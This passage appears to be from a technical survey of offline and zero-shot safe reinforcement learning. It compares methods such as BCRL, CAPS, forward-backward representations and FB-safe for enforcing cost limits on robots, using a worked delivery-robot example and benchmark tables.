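Uniform sampling yields mostly loose budgets. If a step costs at most 1 and γ is 0.99, the highest discounted cost is 100. Only about 3% of the budgets drawn for route C would then be 5 or less, so the policy would be trained on few examples of the strictest limits.

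#### Comparison with exact solutions

In a small grid world with known rules, a linear program can compute the best policy that satisfies the constraint. Brahmanage and Kumar compared BCRL with this exact solution at two budgets, varying the probability that the agent moves as intended. Both methods always satisfied the constraint. BCRL got slightly less reward when movement was noisy, and the gap closed as the noise fell. They show this only in a plot and call the gap small. Because the rules are known, the experiment tests the budget update more than the harder problem of estimating V from limited data.

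On DSRL, Brahmanage and Kumar report that BCRL stayed within the cost limit on all 38 tasks and had the highest reward among the safe methods on 16 of them. On three tasks, its cost was 0.97 to 0.99 times the limit. They used the soft update for the SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym tasks and the simple update for the driving tasks, which they treat as deterministic. Their own run of CAPS agrees closely with its published results, so the comparison with CAPS is more credible than the one with CCAC.

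#### Navigating the Singapore Strait

They also trained the methods on about two years of recorded ship tracks from the strait. In the tests, one simulated ship followed the learned policy while the surrounding vessels replayed their recorded paths. The agent earned a reward for reaching its goal and incurred a cost for coming within 555 metres of another vessel. The tests used the 20% most congested scenarios, with 100 episodes for each of three seeds. The baselines included LSPC, one of the methods that Xue and colleagues combined with PROCO.

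| | Close encounters | Reached the goal | Average distance from the captain's track | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded captains | 30% | 100% | 0 m | 4.4 |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 52 m | 3.7 |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 87 m | 5.7 |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 252 m | 8.5 |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 371 m | 21.4 |

CCAC had the fewest close encounters but never reached its goal, and its average speed was about 42 knots. BCRL stayed closest to the captains' behaviour. Its advantage over the captains in close encounters is small, given that a rate of 26% over 300 episodes has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. CAPS had fewer encounters than BCRL but reached the goal less often. The other ships could not react to the agent, though real ships would. The reported figures cover only one setting per method, so the test shows that BCRL can learn from real records, but not that it can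 adapt to a new limit using such data.

### What each method must estimate, and where it fails

All three offline methods depend on cost estimates, but estimation errors affect them at different points. CAPS needs an accurate Q_c for the few actions its policies propose in the states it reaches at deployment. BCRL needs an accurate Q_c for every recorded action, because Q_c determines which budgets the action is paired with in training. If Q_c puts the cost of route A at 14, BCRL will train the policy to take A at a budget of 15, even if the true cost is higher. With the soft update, BCRL also needs V and Q_c at deployment to track the budget. CCAC needs a generator that produces realistic states and a classifier that identifies which actions stay within any given budget.

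Scarce data on cautious behaviour affects the three methods differently. Suppose that, with only 20 recorded trips on route C, the network estimates its cost as 6 instead of 2, and the operator sets a limit of 5. CAPS finds no action within the limit, so it picks the one with the lowest estimated cost, which is still route C. BCRL has no training example for a limit of 5 at the depot, so its network has to extrapolate. CCAC has the recorded cost of 2 as a label, but its classifier may be unreliable there because it has so few such examples.

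If the records contain no violations, none of these methods can learn which actions are unsafe. Q_c is then 0 everywhere, so CAPS allows every action and BCRL pairs every action with every budget. CCAC labels every pair as within budget. This is consistent with the PROCO tests, in which CAPS was rarely safe without artificial violations.

The methods are too cautious when the data lacks an escape route. If route A has a side exit that no recorded robot ever took, the estimated cost of A stays at 30, and the robot avoids A even though it could have used part of it safely.

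All three methods need new labels and more training for a new cost function, such as closeness to the school. CAPS can keep its reward estimates, learn only a new Q_c, and then derive its policies again. BCRL also has to repeat its reward training, because the budgets in its examples come from the old cost.

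## One representation that can value any reward or cost

CCAC, CAPS and BCRL each estimate the value of particular reward and cost signals. An agent can instead learn which states its policies will visit, and the operator can assign rewards and costs to those states afterwards. Training then needs only recorded states, actions and next states.

### Predicting visits instead of rewards

The successor measure M of a policy π is the expected discounted number of visits to each state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π:

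M^π(s, a, s′) = P(s₁ = s′) + γ P(s₂ = s′) + γ² P(s₃ = s′) + …

Here s₁ is the next state, s₂ the one after it, and so on. For any reward function r that depends on the state, the value of the action is

Q^π_r(s, a) = sum over all s′ of M^π(s, a, s′) × r(s′)

If r is a cost function, the same sum gives the expected discounted cost. M depends on the environment and the policy, but not on r.

Suppose the delivery robot's world has three states: a street, a plaza and the customer's door. From the street, the robot can cut across the plaza, which takes one step to enter and one step to leave. It can also go round, which has a one in six chance at each step of reaching the door and otherwise leaves the robot on the street. Once at the door, it stays there. With γ = 0.9, the discounted visits from the street are:

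| Choice on the street | Street | Plaza | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut across | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Go round | 3.33 | 0 | 6.67 |

Each row adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. If the operator pays 1 for each step at the door, cutting across is worth 9 and going round 6.67. If the operator also charges 3 for each step in the plaza, cutting across falls to 6, so going round is better. If a school then opens on the street and the operator replaces the plaza charge with a charge of 1 for each step on the street, going round falls to 3.33 and cutting across is better again. The same table gives the values under all three sets of prices.

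A real robot can't store such a table because its states are continuous. Every policy also has its own successor measure, so the robot's designers would have to know in advance which policies it will need.

### The forward-backward representation

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, address both problems with the forward-backward (FB) representation. Each task gets a list of d numbers, the task vector z, and each task vector has its own policy π_z. Two neural networks approximate the successor measures of all these policies:

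M^{π_z}(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) × ρ(s′)

The forward network F describes where the robot will go from s, the backward network B describes how it can get to s′, and ρ(s′) is the share of the dataset in state s′. Each network outputs a vector of d numbers, and FᵀB is the dot product of the two vectors.

Putting this into the formula for Q gives F(s, a, z)ᵀE[r(s′)B(s′)], where E is the average over the states in the dataset. For a reward function R, the task vector and policy are therefore

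z = E[R(s)B(s)]

π_z(s) = the action a that maximises F(s, a, z)ᵀz

With this z, F(s, a, z)ᵀz is the value that π_z achieves on R. Since π_z always takes the action that maximizes this value, no change of action can improve the policy, so it is optimal for R.

In the three-state world, three numbers are enough for an exact representation. Suppose half of the records are on the street, a tenth in the plaza and four tenths at the door. Let B(s′) be a list with 1 in the position of s′ and 0 elsewhere. F is the successor measure divided by ρ, which is (0, 10, 22.5) for cutting across and (6.67, 0, 16.67) for going round. A reward of 1 at the door and −3 in the plaza gives z = (0, −0.3, 0.4). The product of F and z is −3 + 9 = 6 for cutting across and 6.67 for going round, as before.

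If the operator names only a target state and some forbidden ones, Touati and Ollivier suggest setting z to B(target) minus λ times the sum of B over the forbidden states, where λ is a penalty weight the operator has to choose. The formula for Q can also estimate the cost that π_z will incur, as F(s, a, z)ᵀz_c, where z_c = E[C(s)B(s)] is a second vector built from a cost function C.

### The training loss, term by term

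Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, train the two networks by minimising

E[(F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s⁺) − γ F̄(s₁, π_z(s₁), z)ᵀB̄(s⁺))²] − 2 E[F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s₁)]

Here (s, a, s₁) is a recorded step, s⁺ is another state drawn independently from the dataset, and z is a random task vector. Bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks that stay fixed during each update.

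The first term pushes the predicted visits to s⁺ towards γ times the visits predicted from the next state onwards. In the three-state world, a robot in the plaza has 10 discounted visits to the door ahead of it, so a robot about to enter the plaza has 0.9 × 10 = 9. Networks that output 0 everywhere would satisfy this term perfectly. The second term prevents that by raising the prediction for s₁, the state the robot reached next. Both terms come from multiplying out a single squared error, and averaging over s⁺ cancels the division by ρ, so training does not require knowing ρ.

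Two further losses help. One keeps the outputs of B uncorrelated and of a fixed size, because training could otherwise double B and halve F without changing any prediction. The other focuses training on F(s, a, z)ᵀz, the only combination the policy uses. When actions are continuous, a third network learns to output the best action.

Training thus amounts to practising on random reward functions. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this "pseudo reward-free" because the learner needs task vectors but no recorded rewards.

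### Successor features, the older relative

Successor features came before FB and use a similar idea. A researcher chooses d features of the state, such as speed and position, or trains a network to produce them. The agent learns to predict the discounted future sum of each feature. If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, applying the same weights to the predicted sums gives its value, and the resulting policy is optimal for that reward.

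F can be read as the successor features of a rescaled B, so FB and successor-feature methods differ mainly in training. Features that are 0 everywhere satisfy the successor-feature equation, so successor-feature methods need a separate objective to train the features. FB learns its features and predictions together, and outputs of 0 do not solve its equation.

Touati and colleagues compared FB with successor features built in ten different ways on 13 simulated tasks. With a good dataset, FB reached 85% of the score of an ordinary offline algorithm trained separately on each task's rewards. Features derived from the Laplacian, which describes how states connect through the environment's dynamics, also did well, while the other features gave inconsistent results. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) later identified the features that give the best expected performance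 on tasks whose rewards are not weighted sums of those features. These generally differ from the Laplacian features.

### Thin data affects every task at once

The training loss uses π_z(s₁), the action the current policy would take in the next state, and the dataset may not contain that action. An ordinary offline learner risks overestimating the value of such actions for one reward. FB has this risk for every task vector z, since each z leads the policy to different unrecorded actions.

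Sparse data also distorts the task vector z, because z is an average over the dataset. If one recorded state in 10,000 is in the plaza, a charge on the plaza contributes almost nothing to z, and F needs an entry of 1/0.0001 = 10,000 to compensate. Any error in such a large entry is likely to be large too. Users often estimate z from a sample of labelled states. A random sample of 10,000 would have a 37% chance of containing no plaza state, in which case the charge would not affect the policy.

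Jeen, Bewley and Cullen showed the overestimation directly in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023; NeurIPS 2024). On maze tasks, FB predicted higher values as the dataset became smaller and less varied, while its policies achieved low returns. In another test, they deleted every leftward action from a maze dataset. FB then reached neither of the two goals, although the remaining records contained enough information to reach both.

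Their remedy extends conservatism to many tasks. VC-FB draws task vectors z at random and adds a penalty that lowers the predicted value F(s, a, z)ᵀz of actions the policy prefers and raises it for actions in the dataset. It reached both goals in the maze. MC-FB instead lowers the predicted visits FᵀB that follow unfamiliar actions.

They tested both on 100,000 recorded steps from each of three datasets in ExORL, a benchmark of data from exploring simulated robots. Over 17 tasks, the average of the middle half of the scores was 99 for FB, 136 for MC-FB and 148 for VC-FB. VC-FB scored 20% higher than conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard offline algorithm trained on the rewards of each task. On the full datasets, the penalties made little difference (256 for FB, 271 for MC-FB and 267 for VC-FB). On D4RL, a benchmark with narrower data aimed at a single task, FB reached about 10% of CQL's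 score and VC-FB about 68%.

MC-FB's form of caution would make unfamiliar actions look safer if it were applied to costs. It predicts fewer visits after unfamiliar actions, which lowers their value because Jeen and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. But predicting fewer visits to dangerous places also lowers those actions' estimated cost. VC-FB avoids this when the cost is already part of the reward, because it lowers the total score, but it doesn't make a separate cost estimate cautious.

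### BREEZE: learning from recorded actions

Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that FB and MC-FB often learned impossible successor measures. Both predicted many negative values, some very large, even though visits can't be negative. Making the networks larger did not help.

The BREEZE method makes three changes. First, it learns a value V(s, z) for each state by expectile regression over recorded actions, which approximates the value of the best recorded action in that state. V replaces the value of the policy's own action in the loss that focuses on F(s, a, z)ᵀz. Second, the policy is a diffusion model that imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a value above V. At deployment, it proposes several actions and takes the one with the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. Third, F and B use attention, as transformers do.

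BREEZE had the highest return in 9 of 12 combinations of dataset and robot on the full ExORL data, and in 11 of 12 when each dataset was cut to 100,000 steps. The table shows the average return over the 12 combinations.

| Method | Full data | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| FB | 366 | 193 |
| VC-FB | 341 | 211 |
| MC-FB | 368 | 198 |
| BREEZE | 442 | 311 |

VC-FB improved on FB much less here than in its developers' own tests. On the small dataset collected with the exploration method RND, VC-FB scored about 1.3 times as much as FB, and MC-FB scored slightly less than FB. Jeen and colleagues reported 2.5 times for VC-FB. The mix of tasks and the averaging differ, which may explain part of the gap. BREEZE's own results are the best scores reached during training, and someone with only recorded data could not tell when those occurred. The diffusion model also makes BREEZE slower, and its benefit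 varies. Removing it cut the return on the four-legged robot from 725 to 530 but raised it slightly on the two-legged walker, from 693 to 707.

### Which task vectors to practise on

*Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, in FB theory, drawing task vectors from the whole sphere of possible vectors is sufficient for optimality. But this result assumes perfect training, and random vectors can be poor choices for training.

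Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, explain why random task vectors are hard to learn from when the feature space is large. A robot's body and surroundings allow its behaviour to vary in only a few directions of that space, and a random task vector is almost perpendicular to all of them. Every policy then scores about the same, so the learner can't tell which is better. For random task vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, the variance in return between policies averages V/d, where V is the total variance of the discounted feature sums that policies can produce. If V is 50, the variance is 1 at d = 50 and 0.05 at d = 1,000.

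Part of this effect comes from scale. Implementations usually give task vectors a length of √d, which cancels the division by d. A random vector still separates policies less well than one of the same length pointing in a direction in which behaviour varies.

Bendib and colleagues therefore take task vectors from the dataset. They pick random stretches from the recorded trajectories, add up the discounted features along each stretch and scale the sum to length 1, which gives the task vector that assigns the stretch its highest reward. They fit a smooth distribution to these vectors and train the policy on samples from it, leaving the rest of the method unchanged.

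Using task vectors from the data instead of random ones raised the average score by 20% across three simulated robots and several ways of learning features, including FB. Results were better in 13 of 15 comparisons and similar in the other two. The advantage grew with d. Scores with random vectors often fell rapidly once d passed 100, and on two of the robots they were close to failure at 750 and 1,000, while scores with vectors from the data stayed fairly stable. Mixing in some random vectors generally made the results worse.

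Jeen and colleagues had found the opposite for their penalty. Their method scored 108 when the penalty's task vectors were drawn only from recorded states and 148 when they were random. The two results are compatible, because a penalty has to suppress errors on any task that may come up, while policy training needs tasks on which policies differ.

Training on recorded behaviour has a drawback for safety. A trip through the plaza yields a task vector that rewards being there, while the vector for a rule against entering it points roughly the other way. If most recorded robots crossed the plaza, few training tasks would reward staying out of it. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrepresent feasible behaviour that is rarely recorded. Their main tests used data from an agent built to explore, so those tests don't show how well the method works with heavily skewed records.

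### Can one representation really cover all rewards?

Touati and Ollivier claimed that FB, with perfect training, gives an optimal policy for any reward. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, question whether such training is possible.

Their first objection is that an exact representation would have to be too large. Written as a table with a row and a column for every combination of state and action, the successor measure has full rank, meaning no row is a weighted sum of the others. Networks with d outputs can only produce a table of rank at most d, so an exact representation needs d to be at least the number of combinations. With continuous states, d would have to be infinite. For any smaller d, some reward functions have arbitrarily large errors in their estimated values, because doubling a reward that the features miss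 also doubles the error. Doubling a reward doesn't change the best policy, though, so a large error in value does not by itself mean that the robot behaves badly.

The second objection is that training may not converge. Ordinary value learning for a fixed policy shrinks the gap between any two estimates by a factor of γ at each update, so it converges to a single solution. This guarantee does not carry over to FB, because changing F also changes the policy whose visits F predicts. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach do not show that FB diverges, and they leave convergence as an open problem.

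A test of convergence used a world with three states, where one action keeps the agent in the starting state and the other two each lead to a different state that it can never leave. After 100,000 training steps, FB's error in the successor measure (relative to ρ) was still 0.04, and its policies diverged from the optimal ones by 0.01. These errors are small, but the networks should be able to solve this problem exactly.

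#### One-step FB

Their alternative, one-step FB, removes the circular dependence. F no longer takes z as an input, and the next action in the loss comes from the dataset instead of the policy. F and B therefore describe the visits of the behaviour policy, which doesn't change during training. The task vector z is computed as before, and the new policy picks the action with the highest F(s, a)ᵀz in each state. In the three-state world, the errors fell below 10⁻⁷. One-step FB has an easier target, though, because it only has to predict the visits of one fixed policy.

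This also keeps unrecorded actions out of the training of F and B, but the policy improves on the recorded behaviour by only one step. Suppose most recorded robots that entered a side street then turned into the plaza. One-step FB would count those plaza visits in the side street's cost, even though a careful robot could enter the street and turn the other way. This overestimates the cost, which is safe but may rule out useful routes. If the recorded robots were careful, one-step FB makes a street look safe when it is safe only for a careful driver.

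One-step FB was best or close to best in five of ten groups of benchmark tasks. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach report an average gain of 24% over FB, but the ratio of one-step FB's score to FB's averages 1.4 across the ten groups, partly because a rise from 2 to 3 counts as a 50% gain. The largest gain was on the four-legged robot, from 246 to 645. FB may have been unusually weak there, since Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues measured FB scores from 222 to 671 on the same robot, depending on the dataset.

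#### What is left of the claim

Touati and Ollivier had already raised part of this objection in their 2021 paper. They wrote that exact representations need a large d, that smaller ones give approximations, and that the method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as 0. They also proved that approximate networks give approximately optimal policies. If the average error in FᵀB is at most ε for every starting state and action, the loss in value is at most 3ε/(1 − γ) for rewards between 0 and 1. No policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/3. In the three-state example, the quantities that FᵀB has to match go up to 25.

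Touati and colleagues narrowed the claim in 2022. For a finite d, the policies are exactly optimal only for rewards in the span of B, meaning weighted sums of its d outputs. For other rewards, the evidence is empirical, such as the policies reaching 85% of the score of task-specific training.

FB also returns policies that maximise a single reward, which is not enough for some goals. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) points out that FB's set of policies may not contain the solution when the objective is not linear in the visits. This can happen with a cost limit. The delivery robot's best policy at a limit of 15 mixes routes A and B, but a policy that always picks the highest-scoring route cannot mix them.

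### Rewards that the features cannot express

Suppose the robot's representation has only two features, one for the door and one shared by the street and the plaza. The operator assigns a cost of 1 to each step in the plaza. The closest approximation the features can express, weighted by the records, assigns a cost of 0.1/0.6 = 0.17 to each step in either place. Cutting across the plaza then appears to cost 0.17 and going round 0.56, so the robot cuts across, even though the operator's cost was meant to keep it out.

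Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, published in October 2026, study how to choose z for such rewards. The usual method is least squares, which minimises the average squared error of the reconstructed reward. When a few states matter most, the many others dominate this average. Their bound on the lost value is

loss in value ≤ (difference in visits between the two policies) × (largest error in the reward)

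The two policies are the best one for the true reward and the best one for the reconstructed reward. In the two-feature example, the visits differ by 6.67 in total and the largest reward error is 0.83, so the bound is 5.6, while the actual loss is 1. By this bound, an inaccurate reward causes no loss if it leads to the same visits.

Their method, BLS, starts from the least-squares vector and adjusts it by gradient descent. It splits the labelled states into a high-reward and a low-reward group. One loss term widens the gap between the two groups' reconstructed rewards, and a second keeps the reconstruction close to the least-squares one. The networks stay fixed, and 500 adjustment steps take less than a second on one of the benchmarks.

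On nine navigation and manipulation tasks with sparse rewards, BLS raised the average success rate over five kinds of features from 28.7% to 35.1%. With FB features the gain was smaller, from 40.8% to 44.8%. Two methods that adapt through 20 episodes of interaction with the task reached 20.8% and 27.7%. On tasks with a reward at every step, BLS improved 18 of 20 in one benchmark and 42 of 45 in another, usually by a smaller margin. All results are averages over three seeds. The best balance between the two terms depends on how sparse the reward is, which the user has to judge.

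More features alone do not solve the problem. Tu and colleagues varied d on a task in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze. They used features from a method called HILP and the same number of labelled states each time. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Number of features d | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 70.9 | 74.3 | 59.2 | 25.3 | 9.2 | 22.0 |
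| BLS | 84.7 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.6 | 82.7 |

A cost function that is 1 in a few dangerous states and 0 elsewhere is also sparse, so least squares is likely to blur it in the same way. BLS would only partly help because it scales the final vector to length 1. This is harmless when the agent only needs to rank actions, but an estimated cost must also be the right size to compare with a limit. If the features describe the street and the plaza identically, no task vector can give them different costs.

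## Enforcing a cost function first specified at deployment

When a city bans delivery robots from the street outside a school, it creates a cost function that was not part of the robots' training. With a forward-backward (FB) representation, an operator can estimate values for this new cost function without further training. To enforce the ban, the operator also has to predict each available policy's cost under the rule and find a policy that stays within the limit.

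### Searching for the multiplier without running the robot

The FB formula that values a reward works for a cost function C as well. The expected discounted cost of taking action a and then following π_z is

cost = F(s, a, z)ᵀz_C, where z_C = E[C(s)B(s)]

The vector z selects the policy and z_C prices its visits, and the two need not match. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) calls this zero-shot policy evaluation. An operator can use it to search for the multiplier λ:

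1. Label a sample of recorded states with the reward and the new cost, and compute z_R = E[R(s)B(s)] and z_C.
2. For a candidate λ, form z_λ = z_R − λz_C. Both terms are averages, so this is the task vector for the reward R − λC.
3. Average F(s₀, a₀, z_λ)ᵀz_C over likely starting states s₀, where a₀ is the action that the policy for z_λ takes there. The result is that policy's predicted cost.
4. Keep the smallest λ whose predicted cost is within the limit κ.

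This procedure is a derivation from FB's formulas. Nobody appears to have published or tested it in this form.

With exact networks the search is easy because the predicted cost never rises as λ increases. Suppose λ₂ > λ₁, and the best policies for λ₁ and λ₂ have predicted costs C₁ and C₂. Each policy scores at least as well as the other at its own λ. Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0, so C₂ cannot exceed C₁. The operator can therefore halve the interval repeatedly, and ten halvings of the range from 0 to 10 locate λ to within 0.01. With imperfect networks the predicted cost may rise and fall as λ increases, so trying a grid of values is safer.

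In the world with a street, a plaza and the customer's door, let the reward be 1 per step at the door and the cost 1 per step in the plaza. Then z_R is (0, 0, 0.4) and z_C is (0, 0.1, 0). Cutting across the plaza has a predicted reward of 9 and a predicted cost of 1, while going round has a predicted reward of 6.67 and no predicted cost. If the operator allows a discounted cost of at most 0.5, the search raises λ to just above 2.33, where the robot starts to prefer going round. If the city then moves the cost from the plaza to the street, z_C becomes (0.5, 0, 0). Cutting across now has a predicted cost of 0, so the search stops at λ = 0.

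The search returns one policy, which may leave part of the limit unused. For the three delivery routes and a limit of 15, it returns route B alone. To get the best mixture of routes A and B, the operator can keep the policies on both sides of the critical λ and draw one at the start of each trip.

The operator can rescale z_λ to a fixed length, as FB implementations usually do with task vectors, but must not rescale z_C, because that would change the predicted cost.

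### Three ways the prediction goes wrong

If the dataset contains no unsafe states, C is 0 in every record and z_C is the zero vector. Then z_λ equals z_R for every λ, the predicted cost is 0, and the search stops at λ = 0. The operator sees a prediction of perfect safety, but the robot pursues its reward without regard to the rule. Counting the unsafe states in the labelled sample would reveal the problem but not solve it. B accepts any state as input, so the operator could enter an invented state in front of the school, but the networks were not trained on states there. Drawing the forbidden zone wider, as the written cost functions in PROCO do, helps only if some recorded states fall inside the wider zone.

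The second failure occurs when the representation is too small to separate the unsafe region from its surroundings. In the earlier example, where the street and the plaza share one feature, cutting across has an estimated cost of 0.17 but a true cost of 1, and going round has an estimated cost of 0.56 but a true cost of 0. With a limit of 0.5, the harmless route appears to break the limit. The search accepts cutting across at λ = 0, and the robot incurs twice the permitted cost.

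An operator can check for this before deployment by reconstructing the cost from the features and comparing it with the labels. If B's outputs are uncorrelated and scaled to unit variance, the reconstruction for state s is B(s)ᵀz_C. A value of 0.17 where the label is 1 means the predicted costs are unreliable for this rule.

The third failure comes from discounting. F predicts discounted visits, but an operator usually limits the total cost of an episode. In an episode of 1,000 steps with 20 violations and γ = 0.99, the discounted cost is 18.2 if the violations all come at the start, 2 if they are spread evenly, and 0.12 if they begin halfway through.

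An operator who assumes violations are spread evenly over the episode would convert a limit of 20 into a discounted limit of 2. A run of 300 consecutive violations starting halfway through the episode would meet that limit, because their discounted sum is only 0.6. Repeating the search during the episode, with the remaining budget as the limit, would detect late violations as they approached, but perhaps too late for the robot to avoid them.

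The errors that F makes on out-of-distribution actions add to all three, because they pass directly into the predicted cost.

### FB-safe: a first attempt

The closest attempt to use FB this way is *Can Zero-shot RL enable test time safety?* (Min, 2025), a post on Joonkyu Min's personal website. It computes the same vectors z_R, z_C and z_R − λz_C, but fixes λ in advance and switches between two policies. The method, FB-safe, follows the policy for R where an estimate Q*_C(s) is at most the limit. Everywhere else it follows the policy for R − λC, which is meant to steer the robot back to safety.

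The post defines Q*_R as F(s, a, z_R)ᵀz_R, the value of the policy that is optimal for R, but Min never writes out the formula for Q*_C. Applying the same definition to C gives F(s, a, z_C)ᵀz_C, which is the cost of the policy that maximizes cost. The cost of the reward policy would instead be F(s, a, z_R)ᵀz_C. The code may compute Q*_C differently.

If this reading is right, FB-safe switches to the policy for R − λC wherever the robot could exceed the cost limit, even if the reward policy would not. This is cautious, but it can make the limit irrelevant. If a running robot could speed at every step, its highest possible discounted cost is about 100 at γ = 0.99, or 50 at γ = 0.98. Both are above 40, the loosest limit in Min's tests, so the robot would always follow the policy for R − λC at every limit tested.

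The multiplier does not depend on the limit either. Min sets it to

λ = E[R(s)] / E[C(s)]

with both averages taken over the dataset. In the three-state world, with 40% of the records at the door and 10% in the plaza, λ is 4. This is above 2.33, so the robot goes round. If 30% of the records were in the plaza, λ would fall to 1.33 and the robot would cut across. More recorded violations therefore make the penalty weaker. If the average reward is negative, as it can be when every step carries a time penalty, λ is negative too and the robot earns a bonus for violations.

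Min tested FB-safe on BulletSafetyGym tasks from the DSRL benchmark, with three seeds, 20 episodes and cost limits of 10, 20 and 40. The baselines were behaviour cloning on safe trajectories, CPQ, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) and COptiDICE, an offline method that corrects the distribution of visited states. The baselines train with reward and cost labels, while FB-safe uses labels only at deployment. Min reports that FB-safe cut costs significantly compared with plain FB and was competitive with the baselines, but the post shows these results only as images. Min also reports that a small λ failed to prevent risky behaviour, and a larger one lowered both cost and reward.

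The evidence is weak because it comes from one student's unreviewed post, which averages scores over the three limits, so a policy can score well while ignoring the limit. The post makes it plausible that a penalty formed after training can reduce violations, but it does not establish that FB-safe can meet a limit the operator chooses.

### Reusing policies from earlier tasks

Estimating a multiplier for a new task without training on it is an older idea. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) did this with a short list of existing policies. The agent first learns several source tasks in one environment, using the same successor features for rewards and constraints. The weights for a new task then give the reward and constraint values of every source policy.

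The constraint requires enough safe behaviour instead of limiting unsafe behaviour, but the two are equivalent. In terms of cost, the method adjusts λ in the usual way, but instead of training a policy for each λ, it picks the source policy with the highest reward minus λ times cost. (As printed, the update of λ uses the policy's reward. The Lagrangian implies the constraint value, so this is probably a misprint.)

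Suppose the delivery robot has source policies for routes A, B and C, the limit is 15, and the step sizes are 0.01, 0.005, 0.0033 and so on. At λ = 0, route A is best and exceeds the limit by 15, so λ rises to 0.15. Route A is still best, so λ rises again to 0.225. At that value route B is best and is 3 units below the limit, so λ falls to 0.215 and then gradually decreases towards 1/6, where A and B tie.

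At deployment, the agent considers every source policy in each state and takes the action with the highest combined score, so it can switch between policies. Feng and colleagues prove that λ converges if some mixture of the source policies meets the constraint. If the robot had only routes A and B and the limit were 5, no mixture would meet the constraint, and λ would keep growing. Their bound on the loss in value grows with the error in λ and with the difference between the new task and the nearest source task, so the method suits variations on familiar tasks better than entirely new rules.

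In a grid world and on two simulated robots, the method visited unsafe states less often than a transfer method that ignores safety and compared favourably with one that avoids risk. The agent learned its source policies by trial and error. It also has to learn the new task's weights from experience in that task unless the operator supplies them, so the method is not always zero-shot.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) applies a similar idea with a single policy. Its method, SafeDSR, learns one set of successor features and predicts reward and cost from it with separate weights. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost. When the cost function changes, a short supervised update fits the new cost weights to labelled examples, and λ changes after each episode in proportion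 to the excess cost.

SafeDSR is quick retraining rather than zero-shot control, because the agent has to experience the new costs. Its successor features also still describe the future under the old policy, whereas FB has a different F for every task vector. Girstl and colleagues report that SafeDSR adapts within a few interactions and is competitive with established methods. They tested it in a two-dimensional maze with four actions, which they say does not fully represent the challenges that modern methods address.

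Successor features may also need a controller that intervenes in the agent's actions at run time. *Stacked Universal Successor Feature Approximators for Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a meaningful improvement over its baselines only when combined with such a controller.

### Objectives beyond a summed reward

FB's policies always take the highest-scoring action, so no single policy can mix routes. Soft FB, introduced by Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, adds a bonus for randomness, so its policies choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If route B scores about 1.6 more than route A, the robot takes A one time in six.

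The length of the task vector controls how random the policy is, from uniformly random at length 0 to nearly deterministic close to length 1. Bagatella and colleagues prove that, with exact training, this family of policies contains a nearly optimal one for any differentiable function of the states and actions visited. These functions include objectives that no reward can express, such as visiting as many places as possible.

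At deployment, soft FB draws 1,024 random task vectors, estimates which states each policy would visit, and keeps the policy with the best value of the objective. The estimate can come from F and B or from a separate generative model of future states. Random search is crude because the task vectors have 50 dimensions, so even the best of the 1,024 will typically be about 60 degrees from the ideal direction. For a reward with a single cost limit, searching over λ avoids this problem because λ is a single number.

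#### Does soft FB test constraints?

Soft FB can enforce a cost function first specified at deployment, but none of the tests involves a danger. In the first, a toy world, the agent picks a point on a plane and stays there. It should end near a target as often as possible, but less than 90% of the time. A deterministic policy either always reaches the target and breaks the constraint or never reaches it. On a scale from 0 to 1, FB scored 0 and soft FB with the generative model scored 0.65 (95% interval ±0.52, three seeds). Soft FB without the generative model also scored 0, so the method needed accurate estimates of which points the policy visits as well as random policies.

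The same toy world offers some support for the λ search, which relies on predicting a plain sum over visits. For a plain reward, which FB predicts in the same way, the rank correlation between its predictions and the measured scores was 0.98, compared with 0.13 for the constrained objective. However, a rank correlation does not show whether a predicted cost has the right size to compare with a limit.

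In the second test, simulated robots should move forward as fast as possible but must spend some time moving backward. The table shows average scores over five seeds with 95% intervals. FB and soft FB both use the generative model here.

| Robot | Random FB policy | FB | Soft FB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 0.13 ± 0.22 | 0.23 ± 0.32 | 0.17 ± 0.19 |
| Running robot (cheetah) | 0.11 ± 0.08 | 0.14 ± 0.18 | 0.23 ± 0.07 |
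| Four-legged robot | 0.03 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.06 | 0.07 ± 0.06 |
| Maze | −0.01 ± 0.11 | 0.53 ± 0.24 | 0.57 ± 0.14 |

Soft FB has no clear advantage over FB on any of them, and outside the maze its interval overlaps that of a randomly chosen FB policy. The constraint is also very weak, since any amount of backward movement satisfies it.

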